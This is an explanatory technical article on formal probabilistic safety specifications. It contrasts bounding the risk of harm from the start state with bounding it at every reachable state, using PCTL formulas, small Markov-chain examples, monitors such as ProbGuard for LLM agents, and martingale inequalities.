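# Bounding the probability of harm at the start or at every reachable state

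## What are the two kinds of bound on the probability of harm?

A probabilistic safety specification is a formal requirement that limits how likely a system is to cause harm. Engineers write them when they cannot rule out harm, usually because the system or its surroundings behave partly at random. A typical specification defines harm, sets a number of steps T, and requires that the probability of harm within T steps be at most p.

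A requirement that the probability of harm be "at most p within T steps" can be read in two ways. The *initial-state bound* requires that, when the system starts, the probability of harm within the first T steps be at most p. The *every-state bound* requires that, from every state the system may reach in which harm has not yet occurred, the probability of harm within the next T steps be at most p. A system can meet the initial-state bound comfortably and still miss the every-state bound by a factor of hundreds.

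The ambiguity matters for a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose equipping an AI system with a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world), a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the specification against the world model. One kind of guarantee they consider is a sound upper bound on the probability of violating the specification. In their formal definition, a specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a rule for choosing actions, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. Whoever writes the specification must choose whether the number is the risk as seen from the starting state or the worst risk over all the states the system can reach, since the definition allows both.

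### Chains, decisions, and what the agent knows

Both bounds are claims about a mathematical model of the system. The simplest suitable model is a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for a household agent that runs on a large language model. Each state in the chain records facts such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. When the stove is off and the agent is in the kitchen, the probability that the stove is on in the next state is 31/184, or about 17%. This figure comes from counting transitions in records of the agent's behaviour.

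These probabilities depend only on the present state, so the state must include anything about the past that affects the risk. Wang and colleagues' safety rule for the kitchen, for example, is that the agent must not leave it for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. To express this rule, the state must record the elapsed time as well as the agent's location and whether the stove is on.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices to a Markov chain. At each state an agent takes an action, which determines the transition probabilities. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) use an eight-by-eight grid in which some cells are unsafe. An agent crosses the grid from the upper-left corner to the lower-right. At each step it chooses to stay put or move to an adjacent cell, but with a 20% chance it moves at random instead.

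A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Zhou and Li consider only policies that depend on the current state alone ("in this cell, go right"). Once such a policy is fixed, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which every possible event has a definite probability. Dalrymple and colleagues allow more general policies, which use the whole sequence of past observations and actions to assign a probability to each possible next action. Such a sequence, or the corresponding sequence of states, is called a history. A policy that depends on the history still yields a Markov chain if each history counts as a separate state, though the chain may be enormous.

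Histories become hard to avoid when the agent cannot see the state. If the household agent has gone to the front porch to fetch a package, it no longer sees the burner. It can still have a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. For example, it might assign probability 0.9 to the burner being off and 0.1 to it being on. A smell of smoke would change those probabilities even if the burner stayed the same.

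### A logic with probabilities in it

Stating either bound exactly requires a language that can express both deadlines and probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues list probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which they credit to Hansson and Jonsson (1994), among the possible languages for safety specifications. PCTL grew out of computation tree logic, an older logic without probabilities, which can only require that harm never occur on any run of the system or that some run avoid it. A machine that fails once in a billion runs and a machine that fails every day both violate the requirement that no run ever reaches harm. PCTL replaces "on all runs" and "on some run" with a condition on the probability of the runs.

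Its formulas come in two sorts. A state formula is true or false of a single state. The simplest state formulas are labels such as *harm*, which somebody has to attach to the right states beforehand; Wang and colleagues leave that job to experts in the domain. (For open-ended systems the labelling is a serious problem in its own right, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer only a starting point for a definition of harm, in terms of causes and of outcomes worse than some default.) The signs ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then" combine state formulas into larger ones. A path formula is true or false of a whole run, that is, an endless sequence of states. Three kinds of path formula are enough here:

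| Path formula | Reading | True of a run when |
|---|---|---|
| F≤T a | a within T steps | a holds now or at one of the next T states |
| G a | always a | a holds now and at every later state |
| a W b | a, weak until b | a holds at every state before the first b, or forever if b never comes |

The weak until is the least familiar of these. It fits the rule that an agent must authenticate before it accesses data, which appears in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety methods for language-model agents. As a path formula, the rule is "no access, weak until authenticated". The ordinary until would be too strict because it requires the agent to authenticate eventually, and an agent that never authenticates and never accesses the data hasn't broken the rule. The survey recommends a probabilistic version, in which the probability of access without prior authentication must be below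 0.01. Of the studies it covers, only the one by Wang and colleagues treats safety probabilistically.

The operator P connects the two sorts of formula. According to *The P operator*, a manual page for PRISM, a program that checks such formulas on models, P with a bound and a path formula is true in a state if the probability of the path formula, over the paths from that state, meets the bound. Let f_T(s), the *T-step risk* at a state s, be the total probability of the runs that start at s and reach harm within T steps. Then P≤p[F≤T harm] is true at s exactly when f_T(s) ≤ p. PRISM can also compute f_T(s) itself, given the query P=?[F≤T harm].

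A run either reaches harm within T steps or stays safe for all T steps, so requiring the probability of harm to be at most p is equivalent to requiring the probability of survival to be at least 1 − p. Wang and colleagues use the survival form.

In an MDP, the probability of harm depends on the policy as well as the state. If no policy is fixed, PRISM treats the formula as true only if the bound holds for all possible policies. This suits a certifier who knows the machine but not how its controller will behave. A certifier assessing a particular agent first fixes the agent's policy, then checks the resulting Markov chain.

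P is useful for the every-state bound because a formula such as P≤p[F≤T harm] is true or false of a state, so it can stand wherever a label could, including inside another temporal operator. Brázdil, Forejt and colleagues introduce the logic in *The Satisfiability Problem for Probabilistic CTL* with such a formula, written here as P=1[G(a → P≥0.2[F b])]. They interpret it to mean that in each reachable state that satisfies a, the probability of visiting a state that satisfies b is at least 0.2. Formulas with one P inside another are called *nested formulas*.

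### The two bounds in symbols

Let s0 be the state in which the system starts. The initial-state bound is the requirement that this formula be true at s0:

P≤p[F≤T harm]

Starting from s0, the probability that harm occurs within T steps is at most p, or f_T(s0) ≤ p, where f_T is the T-step risk.

Zhou and Li apply a bound of this kind to a grid, capping the probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps of the starting corner. Their simulated expert's policy has a risk of 24.6%. A learning algorithm imitated the expert from 10,000 demonstrations, all of which happened to avoid the unsafe cells, and produced a policy with a risk of 82.6%, since nothing in the demonstrations distinguished those cells from their neighbours. Their own method, which adds a PCTL check to the learning loop, produced a policy with a risk of 19.0% under a ceiling of 20%, and one with a risk of 4.2% under a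 ceiling of 5%.

All of these percentages are for an agent at the start. If bad luck pushes an agent with the 19.0% policy into a cell next to an unsafe one, its risk from there could well be much higher, and the specification doesn't limit it.

The every-state bound places one. It is the requirement that this formula be true at s0:

P≥1[G(¬harm → P≤p[F≤T harm])]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside. The innermost part is the formula of the initial-state bound, but it must now be true at whatever state the run has reached. The condition "¬harm →" exempts states where harm has already occurred, because they could never pass this test. G applies the test at every step of the run, and P≥1 requires that the runs that pass at every step have total probability 1. The whole formula therefore means that in every reachable state s where harm has not yet occurred, the T-step risk f_T(s),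 which is the probability that harm occurs within the next T steps, is at most p.

Under the every-state bound, the count of T steps restarts at each state. After seven steps, this bound covers the period ending at step T + 7, while the initial-state bound still covers the period ending at step T.

People confuse the two partly because both formulas are formally claims about s0. A verifier returns a single true or false for each. Only the nested P makes the truth of the claim at s0 depend on the risk at other states.

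ProbGuard, a monitor built by Wang and colleagues, puts an idea similar to the every-state bound into practice. It runs alongside the agent, estimates from the current state the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes when the estimate drops below a threshold. In the kitchen example, this probability is high when the agent lights the stove and falls with every minute the agent spends elsewhere. Repeating the calculation at each state captures that decline, which a single calculation at the start would miss. Wang and colleagues report that, in their household tests, a version that re-prompts the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65% and kept about 80% of the task completion of an unmonitored agent. A stricter version that halts the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by about 94% but reduced task completion further.

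Still, running the monitor differs from proving the bound. ProbGuard estimates the chance of staying safe over the whole future, rather than over a window of T steps. More importantly, it reacts when the agent reaches a state with too much risk, whereas a system that satisfies the every-state bound has no such reachable state.

### A system that passes one and fails the other

A chain with four states can satisfy one bound but not the other. From s0, the system moves to a rare state r with probability 0.001, and otherwise to a safe state n. From r, it moves to the harm state with probability 0.5, and otherwise to n. It never leaves n or the harm state. For example, r could be the state in which the household agent is locked out on the porch with a pan on the burner. In this example, T = 10 and p = 0.001.

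| State | Next state | Ten-step risk | At most 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | r (0.001) or n (0.999) | 0.0005 | yes |
| r | harm (0.5) or n (0.5) | 0.5 | no |
| n | n | 0 | yes |
| harm | harm | 1 | exempt |

The only way to get from s0 to harm is through r, so the risk at s0 is the product of the probabilities along that path, 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. This is half of what the initial-state bound allows, so the system meets that bound.

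At r the risk is 0.5, which is 500 times the ceiling. Since r is reachable and harm has not yet occurred there, the every-state bound fails. The nested formula gives the same result. Its inner part, P≤0.001[F≤10 harm], is true at s0 and n but false at r. Every run that passes through r therefore breaks the "always" condition, including the half that end safely in n. The runs that never visit r have total probability 0.999, but the outer operator requires 1, so the formula is false at s0.

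Any T of two or more gives the same risks as ten steps, because every run has settled in n or in harm after two. Making r rarer makes the initial-state bound easier to satisfy but doesn't help with the every-state bound. If the system moved to r with probability one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the risk at s0 would fall to 0.0000005, well within the initial-state bound, but the risk at r would still be 0.5. To satisfy the every-state bound with p at 0.001, a designer would have to make r less dangerous or unreachable.

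In a million independent runs of the original system, about a thousand reach r and about five hundred end in harm. An insurer who covers all million runs can use the probability 0.0005, but an operator who has just watched one of them enter r needs the updated probability, which is 0.5.

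## What exactly does the every-state formula require?

The guard "¬harm →" in the nested formula looks like a technicality, and it would be natural to leave it out:

P≥1[G P≤p[F≤T harm]]

Without the guard, the every-state formula is true exactly when harm is unreachable. F≤T counts the present state, so the T-step risk at a harm state is 1 for any T, which exceeds any p below 1. A single reachable harm state therefore makes the formula false at s0. If there is none, the risk is 0 at every reachable state and the formula is true. The formula is thus equivalent to P≥1[G ¬harm], which contains neither p nor T, so setting p = 0.001 has the same effect as setting p = 0.

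Making the system safer doesn't make the unguarded formula true unless harm becomes unreachable. In the four-state example, suppose a designer cuts the rare state r's chance of leading to harm from 0.5 to 0.0005. Every state before harm is then within the ceiling of 0.001, but the formula is still false because the harm state is reachable and exceeds the ceiling.

### Two ways to exempt the harm state

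The guard applies the inner test only at states without the label *harm*. A weak until does nearly the same job:

P≥1[P≤p[F≤T harm] W harm]

The weak until requires the inner formula to be true at every state before the first harm and requires nothing afterwards. It is equivalent to the guarded formula if harm is permanent, as in the four-state example, but the two differ when a run can leave the harm state. Suppose *harm* marks the moment when a warehouse robot hits a shelf, after which the robot carries on working. The guarded formula applies again as soon as the robot backs away, so a robot that becomes accident-prone after its first collision violates it. The weak until places no requirement on what happens after that collision. It is the more literal translation, since the every-state bound covers only states in which harm has not yet occurred. The rest of the discussion assumes that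 the modeller makes harm permanent, so the two formulas are equivalent.

The same choice arises in the PRISM software. Its FAQ gives the check filter(forall, "safe" => P<0.01 [ F "error" ]), which tests whether the probability of reaching an error is below 0.01 from every reachable state labelled "safe". It also gives a version that covers all reachable states. With "error" as the harm, that version fails if any error state is reachable. The user decides which states to label "safe", and the label need not mean "no error yet". Labelling fewer states "safe" weakens the requirement because it exempts more states.

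### Harm without a run-up

When harm states are exempt, the every-state bound still applies to the states just before them. Suppose the system can reach a state s in which harm has not yet occurred, and the next step from s leads to harm with probability x. The T-step risk at s is then at least x for any T ≥ 1, so the bound requires x ≤ p. The bound also covers harm that is several steps away. If T is ten and there is a 30% chance at s that harm will occur seven steps later, s violates the bound for any p below 30%.

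The every-state formula therefore requires that, on any run that ends in harm, the T-step risk stay at or below p until the last state before harm, then jump to 1 in a single step. For example, a machine that breaks down without warning with probability 0.0001 at each step has a ten-step risk of 1 − 0.9999^10, or about 0.0009996. This risk stays the same until the breakdown and is just under a ceiling of 0.001, so the machine satisfies the formula. When a household agent wanders away from a lit stove, however, the risk climbs with every minute of absence, so the agent passes only if something stops the climb before the risk exceeds p.

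The formula permits some sudden failures but rules out gradual ones that are equally likely and equally bad. The usual defence of this seemingly perverse result is that somebody could have stopped the gradual failure, but whether that's true depends on the system, and the formula doesn't include that condition.

### The same machine in more detail

Because of how the every-state formula treats gradual failures, it can give different verdicts on two correct models of the same machine. In a coarse model, the system moves from s straight to harm with probability x, and otherwise to a safe state where it stays. In a detailed model, it moves from s to a warning state w with probability x, and otherwise to the same safe state. From w it moves to harm with probability 1.

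| | Coarse model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Route to harm | s → harm | s → w → harm |
| Risk at s | x, for T ≥ 1 | x, for T ≥ 2 |
| Risk at w | no such state | 1 |
| Initial-state bound from s, if 0 < x ≤ p | holds | holds |
| Every-state bound, if 0 < x ≤ p | holds | fails |

In both models, harm happens on exactly those runs that take the branch of probability x, so the risk at s is x, though the detailed model needs one extra step. In the detailed model, w is reachable whenever x is above 0, and the risk at w is 1. The every-state bound therefore fails in that model for every p below 1, even if x is one in a billion.

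Suppose that in state s a car is taking a wet bend, and the harm is a collision with a tree. An engineer who records the car's state every ten seconds may never record the skid that comes before the collision. Another who records it every tenth of a second (and makes T a hundred times larger, to cover the same period) gets many states in which the car is already sliding and the risk is close to 1. Many physical harms have a similar run-up when recorded in enough detail. For those harms, adding detail brings the guarded formula closer to the unguarded one, which permits no harm at all.

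Removing detail is less troublesome than adding it. In *Probably Safe or Live*, Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014) study properties of the tree of all possible runs, with probabilities marked on its branches. They define "strong safety" properties, which remain true under two kinds of edit to this tree: repeating a state, and deleting a state and multiplying the probabilities on either side of it. Deleting w from the detailed model gives the coarse model, because x × 1 = x. Their grammar for these properties covers the every-state formula without a deadline (with F in place of F≤T). For that version, a system that passes in a detailed model still passes after an analyst deletes states.

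The reverse isn't guaranteed. Inserting w differs from repeating s because w comes after the random event, while a repeated s comes before it and carries the same risk as s. With a deadline, deleting a state can also make a passing model fail, because it brings later harm one step closer. If the risk of harm within ten steps is exactly p, a deletion can move harm from step eleven to step ten and raise the risk above p. Still, a pass on a detailed model is generally better evidence than a pass on a coarse one.

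There's a good case that this sensitivity is a defect. The collision and its probability are the same in both models, and a sensor logging the skid doesn't make the collision any worse for the people the car hits. A supplier could also turn a fail into a pass by choosing a longer time step.

The opposing case is that the every-state bound is meant to limit the situations a system may get into, not to measure how often people get hurt. If the car does pass through a state in which a collision is nearly certain, the detailed model includes a fact that the coarse one leaves out, and a regulator may reasonably want to know it. If the skid leaves time to brake, the model should include the braking, which would lower the risk at w and might allow the system to legitimately pass.

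The second argument is convincing only where someone or something could act at w. In the detailed model nothing can, because harm is certain after w. The formula therefore in effect requires x = 0 at s in that model but allows any x up to p in the coarse model of the same machine, although the actual danger at s is the same in both. A sensible remedy is to settle what counts as a state before computing a verdict, for example one state for each moment at which the controller or an operator can observe the system and choose what to do. A half-second skid between two readings then gets no state of its own, but a five-second skid does. A skid that no sensor can detect is a harder case. Another option is to keep w in the model and exempt it with a narrower guard, such as a "safe" label that excludes skidding cars, although whoever writes the label then decides which dangers count.

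### "With probability 1" and "in every reachable state"

Reading the outer operator P≥1 as "every reachable state passes" needs an argument, because an event with probability 1 can still fail to occur on some runs. Someone who tosses a fair coin forever gets heads at some point with probability 1, but endless tails is a possible run.

Katoen (2018) proves in the lecture slides *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* that "always" has no such exceptions. If some reachable state fails the test, a finite path leads to it from s0. The probability of that path is above 0 because it is a product of finitely many transition probabilities, each above 0. Every run that begins with this path violates "always", so the runs that pass have a total probability below 1. Conversely, if no reachable state fails, no run contains a failing state. The argument uses only finite paths, so it also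 holds in chains with infinitely many states, as long as the states are countable (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on).

The outer operator, "always, with probability 1", therefore depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Changing the likelihood of a transition without removing it can alter the verdict only by changing the T-step risks inside the formula. By contrast, "eventually, with probability 1" can depend on how likely the transitions are. Katoen describes an infinite chain in which runs reach a particular state with probability 1 if a parameter is at most 1/2, and with a lower probability if it is above 1/2, though the same transitions are possible in both cases.

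A policy with memory gives rise to a countable chain when each history is treated as a separate state, because a finite MDP has only countably many finite histories. "Every reachable state" then means every history that can occur. The same MDP state may satisfy the bound after one history and violate it after another, since the policy may act differently in the two cases.

The equivalence fails when states vary continuously, as temperatures, positions and speeds do. Tkachev and Abate (2014), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, work with PCTL on such state spaces. Their models specify the probability of moving from a state into a *set* of states, and the probability of hitting any single state may be zero. For example, suppose a device moves at every step to a random position between 0 and 1, with all positions equally likely, and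 that harm follows for certain if it lands on exactly 0.5 and never otherwise. The probability of landing on 0.5 is zero at each step, and so is the sum over all steps. The every-state formula is therefore true, even though position 0.5 has risk 1.

In continuous spaces, then, P≥1[G …] can only mean that *almost* every state passes, with runs entering the set of exceptions with probability zero. This seldom matters much, because the formula misses only isolated spikes in the risk. If the risk varies smoothly with position, the neighbours of 0.5 are dangerous too, and together they have a positive probability, so the formula is false, as it should be.

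Approximation causes more trouble. Tkachev and Abate point out that exact formulas for these risks are generally not available, so a nested formula has to be checked using estimates. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, a state whose estimated risk is at most p − ε certainly passes the inner test, and one whose estimate is above p + ε certainly fails. The states in between remain undecided. Their method evaluates the outer operator on two sets of states, those that certainly pass and those that might. But the estimate for the outer operator also has an error, and an estimate with any error cannot by itself establish that a probability is exactly 1.

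### Tolerating a rare dangerous state

A slightly weaker outer operator leaves room for such errors, and for real systems that can't quite exclude every dangerous state:

P≥1−δ[G(¬harm → P≤p[F≤T harm])]

With δ = 0, this is the every-state bound. With a larger δ, the system may enter states whose T-step risk is above p, as long as the probability of ever doing so is at most δ. The four-state example satisfies the formula exactly when δ is at least 0.001, because the system reaches r with probability 0.001.

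The ceiling p limits the risk in ordinary states, and δ limits the probability of ever leaving them. Neither limits how dangerous the exceptional states are. If r always led to harm, instead of half the time, the four-state example would still satisfy the formula with δ = 0.001.

Whether a system satisfies the intermediate formula also depends much less on how detailed the model is. With x = 0.0005, the detailed model with the warning state w fails the every-state bound but satisfies the intermediate formula with δ = 0.0005. More generally, if a modeller adds states from which harm is certain, the δ that the system needs rises by at most the probability of reaching harm through those states, which is small when harm is rare. A low probability of harm over the whole run, calculated at s0, is enough to guarantee a formula of this kind for some δ.

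The operator G has no deadline, so δ has to cover the system's entire future. This causes no problem in the four-state example, where a run that misses r settles in the safe state n for good. But if n instead sent the system back to s0 for another job, each job would carry a 0.001 chance of entering r. Over an endless series of jobs, the system would enter r with probability 1, so the formula would fail for every δ below 1. The natural fix is to put a deadline on G as well, such as the planned service life. With a deadline of 100 jobs, the probability of entering r at least once is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

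### Violations that show up in finite time

The initial-state bound, the every-state bound and the intermediate formula are all safety properties in the technical sense logicians use. Katoen and colleagues call a property a safety property if every chain that violates it has a finite piece that is enough to establish the violation. One finds this piece by unfolding the chain into its tree of possible runs and cutting the tree off after enough steps that no continuation can make the property true.

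For the initial-state bound, the evidence of a violation is a set of finite paths that lead from s0 to harm within T steps and have a total probability above p. For the every-state bound, it is a path to some state s and a set of such paths from s. In the four-state example, the step from s0 to r and the step from r to harm are enough, because the second has probability 0.5, far above the ceiling. For the intermediate formula, the evidence is a set of paths into high-risk states with a total probability above δ, along with the paths to harm from each of those states. If the probability of ever entering such states is above δ, it exceeds δ after some finite number of steps, so a finite piece of the tree is again enough.

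This evidence is a part of the model, including its probabilities, rather than an observed run. When p is above 0, seeing one system come to harm doesn't refute any of these formulas, because they can all allow harm with some probability.

Confirming a formula is a different matter. The initial-state bound is settled either way after T steps. Formulas with an unlimited G stay open for longer, because however late the cut, a dangerous state may lie beyond it. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, describe the safety fragment of PCTL in these terms, as the formulas whose violation can show up in finite time though their satisfaction can't. (A checker that has the whole of a finite chain can still confirm them, since it doesn't have to unfold anything.)

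Membership of the fragment can be read off a formula's grammar. In the version that Ohlmann and colleagues use, "not" may stand only in front of labels, every probability operator has the form P≥q, and the path formulas are "next" and the weak until. "Always a" qualifies because it is the weak until "a W false". If the deadline is dropped, the intermediate formula can be rewritten to fit:

P≥1−δ[G(harm ∨ P≥1−p[G ¬harm])]

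The sign ∨ means "or" and replaces the implication, and "the probability of harm is at most p" has become "the probability of no harm is at least 1 − p". The grammar has no operator with a deadline, so the version with F≤T is not part of it. That version is still a safety property, because every violation has the finite evidence just described.

Katoen and colleagues exclude strict bounds, such as P<p in place of P≤p, because a chain can violate a strict bound without any finite piece of its tree showing the violation. In one of their examples, a chain stays in its first state with probability 0.2, moves to a harmful state b with probability 0.4, and moves to a state c with probability 0.4. It never leaves b or c. The probability of harm is 0.4 within one step, 0.48 within two and 0.496 within three. It stays below 0.5 for any finite number of steps but is exactly 0.5 over the whole run,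 so the chain violates the requirement that harm have a probability *below* 0.5. Every finite piece is still compatible with that requirement, since the part beyond the cut could be harmless. The chain satisfies the requirement that the probability be *at most* 0.5, and any violation of that requirement would show up in some finite piece. Katoen and colleagues add that for some formulas with strict bounds, PCTL can't express the part of the requirement that is a safety property.

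In the every-state formula, a strict bound on the inner operator would keep the formula in the class as long as T is finite, because T steps are enough to determine whether the risk reaches p. A strict bound on the outer operator, P>1−δ, would take the formula out of the class, because the probability of entering a high-risk state can approach δ just as the probability of b approaches 0.5. PRISM's check for errors has a strict bound and no deadline, so it is also outside the class, though in practice this affects only a state whose risk is exactly 0.01.

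Belonging to the class is useful because some techniques work only for safety properties. Katoen and colleagues cite results showing that monitoring can be made as accurate as one likes only for these properties. But belonging to the class doesn't make the formulas easy to enforce. Ohlmann and colleagues report that nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide, for every formula in the safety fragment, whether some history-dependent policy satisfies it. Their algorithm handles a smaller fragment that allows nested operators but not "or", so it can't handle the guard. It can't handle the other repair either, because it requires the left-hand side of a weak until to be true at the state where the until ends. In that repair the until ends at harm, where the risk is 1 and the left-hand side is therefore false.

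## What does each bound imply about the other, and about longer runs?

Any system that meets the every-state bound also meets the initial-state bound with the same p and T, because the starting state is a reachable state. The converse is false, as shown by the four-state example, where the risk is 0.0005 at the start and 0.5 at the rare state r. The initial-state bound still puts some limit on later risk, but this limit gets weaker as the later state gets rarer.

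### The starting risk is an average of later risks

Because harm is permanent, the risk at the harm state is 1 for any number of steps. From any other state s, the system moves to some next state s′, and its risk from there depends only on s′ and on the number of steps left:

f_{k+1}(s) = Σ P(s, s′) × f_k(s′)

Here P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. *On the Connections Between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (Ramponi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009) derives the same recursion for chains with a continuous state space, with an integral in place of the sum.

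Applying the recursion m times, for any m up to T, gives an identity that covers a longer stretch of the run:

f_T(s0) = Σ Pr(in state s after m steps) × f_{T−m}(s)

The risk at the start is the average of the risks that remain after m steps, weighted by the probability that the system is in each state at that point. Runs that have already come to harm count as a risk of 1. In the four-state example with m = 1, the average is 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.0005.

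No term in this sum is negative, so no term can exceed the total. If the system is in state s after m steps with probability π, then π × f_{T−m}(s) is at most f_T(s0). Under the initial-state bound, f_T(s0) is at most p, so the remaining risk at s is at most p/π.

With p = 0.001, a state that half of all runs pass through at a given step can have a remaining risk of at most 0.002. If one run in a hundred passes through the state, the limit is 0.1. If one in a thousand does, the limit is 1, so the bound doesn't restrict the state's remaining risk. One run in a thousand passes through the state r, so a designer could raise its chance of leading to harm from 0.5 to 1 and the system would still just meet the initial-state bound.

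In *Verifying Reachability Properties in Markov Chains via Incremental Induction*, Polgreen, Brain and colleagues (2019) encounter the same feature in software verification. Without probabilities, a checker can prove safety by finding a set of states that includes the start, excludes failure and has no transitions leading out. That method has no direct equivalent for the initial-state bound, which depends on a sum over many paths. The path through r adds only 0.0005 to the sum, and a verifier that checks only the total can't distinguish one rare, very dangerous state from a slight danger everywhere.

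### Tightening the bound at the start

A designer who can only set a bound at the start might try to protect r by making that bound stricter. The system enters r at step 1, so the next T steps end at step T + 1, and the designer has to bound f_{T+1}(s0). In the four-state example, this equals 0.001 × f_T(r). To keep f_T(r) at or below 0.001, the designer has to require f_{T+1}(s0) to be at most 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶. This bound is a thousand times stricter than the original and covers one more step.

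If the system entered r once in a million runs, the required bound would be 10⁻⁹. The designer therefore needs to know how rare the rarest dangerous state is, and anyone who knows that much about the state could probably calculate its risk directly.

The problem is worse for policies with memory, where each history counts as a separate state. A particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, and longer sequences are rarer still. Because histories can be arbitrarily rare, no positive bound at the start is small enough to limit the probability of harm from every history.

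### How often can the risk get high?

The averaging identity applies to one step at a time, but an operator would like to know how likely the risk is to become high at *any* step of a run.

With the deadline fixed at step T, let M_t be the probability, after t steps, that harm occurs by the deadline. If the system is then in state s, M_t is f_{T−t}(s). By the recursion, the expected value of M_{t+1} over the possible next states is M_t. This makes M_t a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's wealth in a fair game, because each round leaves it unchanged on average.

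According to *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021), successive expectations of any one future quantity, not just harm, form a martingale as information comes in, and Doob gave this construction as his first example of a martingale in 1953. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, apply it to a patient having a series of tests. The doctor's estimate of the probability of disease may rise or fall with each result, but it does not systematically drift in one direction. If the doctor expected the next test to raise the estimate on average, the estimate should already be higher.

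In the four-state example, M_t starts at 0.0005. After one step, it is 0.5 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. After two steps, it is 1 with probability 0.0005 and 0 otherwise. Its average stays at 0.0005 throughout, but its value can rise far above that.

The Doob–Ville maximal inequality limits how often they can do so. For any level q above the starting risk:

Pr(M_t reaches q at some step up to T) ≤ f_T(s0) / q

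*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives a version of the following proof. Suppose we stop each run at the first moment when the risk is at least q, or at the deadline if that never happens. Each step leaves the average risk unchanged, so by Doob's optional stopping theorem the average risk at stopping is still f_T(s0). The risk at stopping is at least q in the runs that reached q and at least 0 in the others. So q times the probability of reaching q is at most f_T(s0), and dividing by q gives the result.

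The older Markov inequality gives the same limit for one step chosen in advance. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) explains that Ville's 1939 version covers all the time steps at once without weakening the limit. Even a thousand chances to reach q don't weaken it, because a run that reaches a high risk accounts, on average, for a correspondingly large share of the starting risk.

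With a starting risk of 0.001, there is at most a 10% chance that the risk of harm by the deadline reaches 0.01, a 1% chance that it reaches 0.1 and a 0.2% chance that it reaches 0.5. For a threshold of q = 0.001, the upper bound is 100%. The initial-state bound therefore limits the chance of a large increase in risk, but puts no useful limit on the chance that the risk rises slightly above p.

For the four-state example and q = 0.5, the inequality gives 0.0005/0.5 = 0.001, which is exactly the probability of entering r, so no general inequality that uses only the starting risk can be tighter. For q = 0.25 the limit is 0.002, but the true probability is still 0.001 because the risk jumps from 0.0005 to 0.5. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) show in *The Blown Lead Paradox* that such jumps over q make the inequality loose.

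### Near misses

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner study live win probabilities in American sports, particularly how high they get for the team that eventually loses. If harm takes the place of victory, their question becomes how often the risk gets high on runs that end safely. Their theorem implies that for each run that ends in harm, on average at most (1 − q)/q runs reach risk q without ending in harm. That allows one near miss per harm at q = 0.5, nine at q = 0.1 and 99 at q = 0.01. In the four-state system, half of the runs that enter r end in harm and half escape, so the limit is again reached exactly.

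All of this holds for true probabilities, but a monitor's estimates may not behave like them. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner examined the win probabilities that ESPN published for 8,276 basketball games from the 2018–2024 NBA seasons. When a team's win probability first crossed 95%, the published figures implied an average 4.2% chance of losing, but such teams lost 6.5% of the time. For American football they found a smaller gap that could be due to chance. An operator would need to run a similar check on the risk estimates before trusting the maximal inequality. Foo and Chang suggest a check that doesn't require observing rare outcomes, in which the operator groups cases by their current estimate and sees whether the next estimate is the same on average.

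### Fixed deadline and rolling window

M_t measures the risk up to one set date, so the period it covers shrinks as the run goes on. The every-state bound uses a rolling window, which always covers the next T steps. The difference is easy to see in the machine from the previous section that breaks down without warning with probability 0.0001 at each step:

| Steps completed without harm | Risk up to step 10 | Risk over the next 10 steps |
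|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0009996 | 0.0009996 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0009996 |
| 9 | 0.0001 | 0.0009996 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0009996 |

The fixed-deadline risk falls as the machine approaches step 10 only because less time remains, not because the machine gets safer. In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) define safety conditions that let an engineer use either a window of constant length or the time left until a fixed deadline.

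The rolling risk is not a martingale, because the far end of its window moves one step later each time the system takes a step. The average of f_T over the next states is therefore f_{T+1}(s) instead of f_T(s). Ramponi and colleagues prove that this kind of probability never falls as the number of steps grows, so the rolling risk stays level or rises on average. The average rise per step is the probability that harm occurs exactly T + 1 steps from now. For the breakdown machine, the rolling risk stays at 0.0009996 on most runs and jumps to 1 on a few, so its average rises.

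A starting figure can still limit the rolling risk if it covers a longer period. Suppose an operator cares about the first N steps. Set one fixed deadline at step N + T. At any step up to N, at least T steps remain before that deadline, so the risk up to the deadline is at least as large as the rolling risk. If the rolling risk ever reaches q in the first N steps, the risk up to the deadline must have reached q too. The maximal inequality then gives:

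Pr(f_T reaches q at some step up to N) ≤ f_{N+T}(s0) / q

We can test this on the version of the four-state system in which the safe state n sends the system back to s0 for another job. A job normally takes two steps, so the system does about 100 jobs in 200 steps. The true probability that it enters r in that time is about 9.5%. With T = 10, we need the probability of harm within 210 steps of the start, which is about 5.1%. Dividing this by 0.5 gives a limit of about 10.2%, close to the true value.

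This result also certifies the intermediate formula, in which the system may enter states with a T-step risk above p as long as the probability of ever doing so is at most δ. Setting q = p in the inequality shows that the formula holds for the first N steps whenever

f_{N+T}(s0) ≤ δ × p

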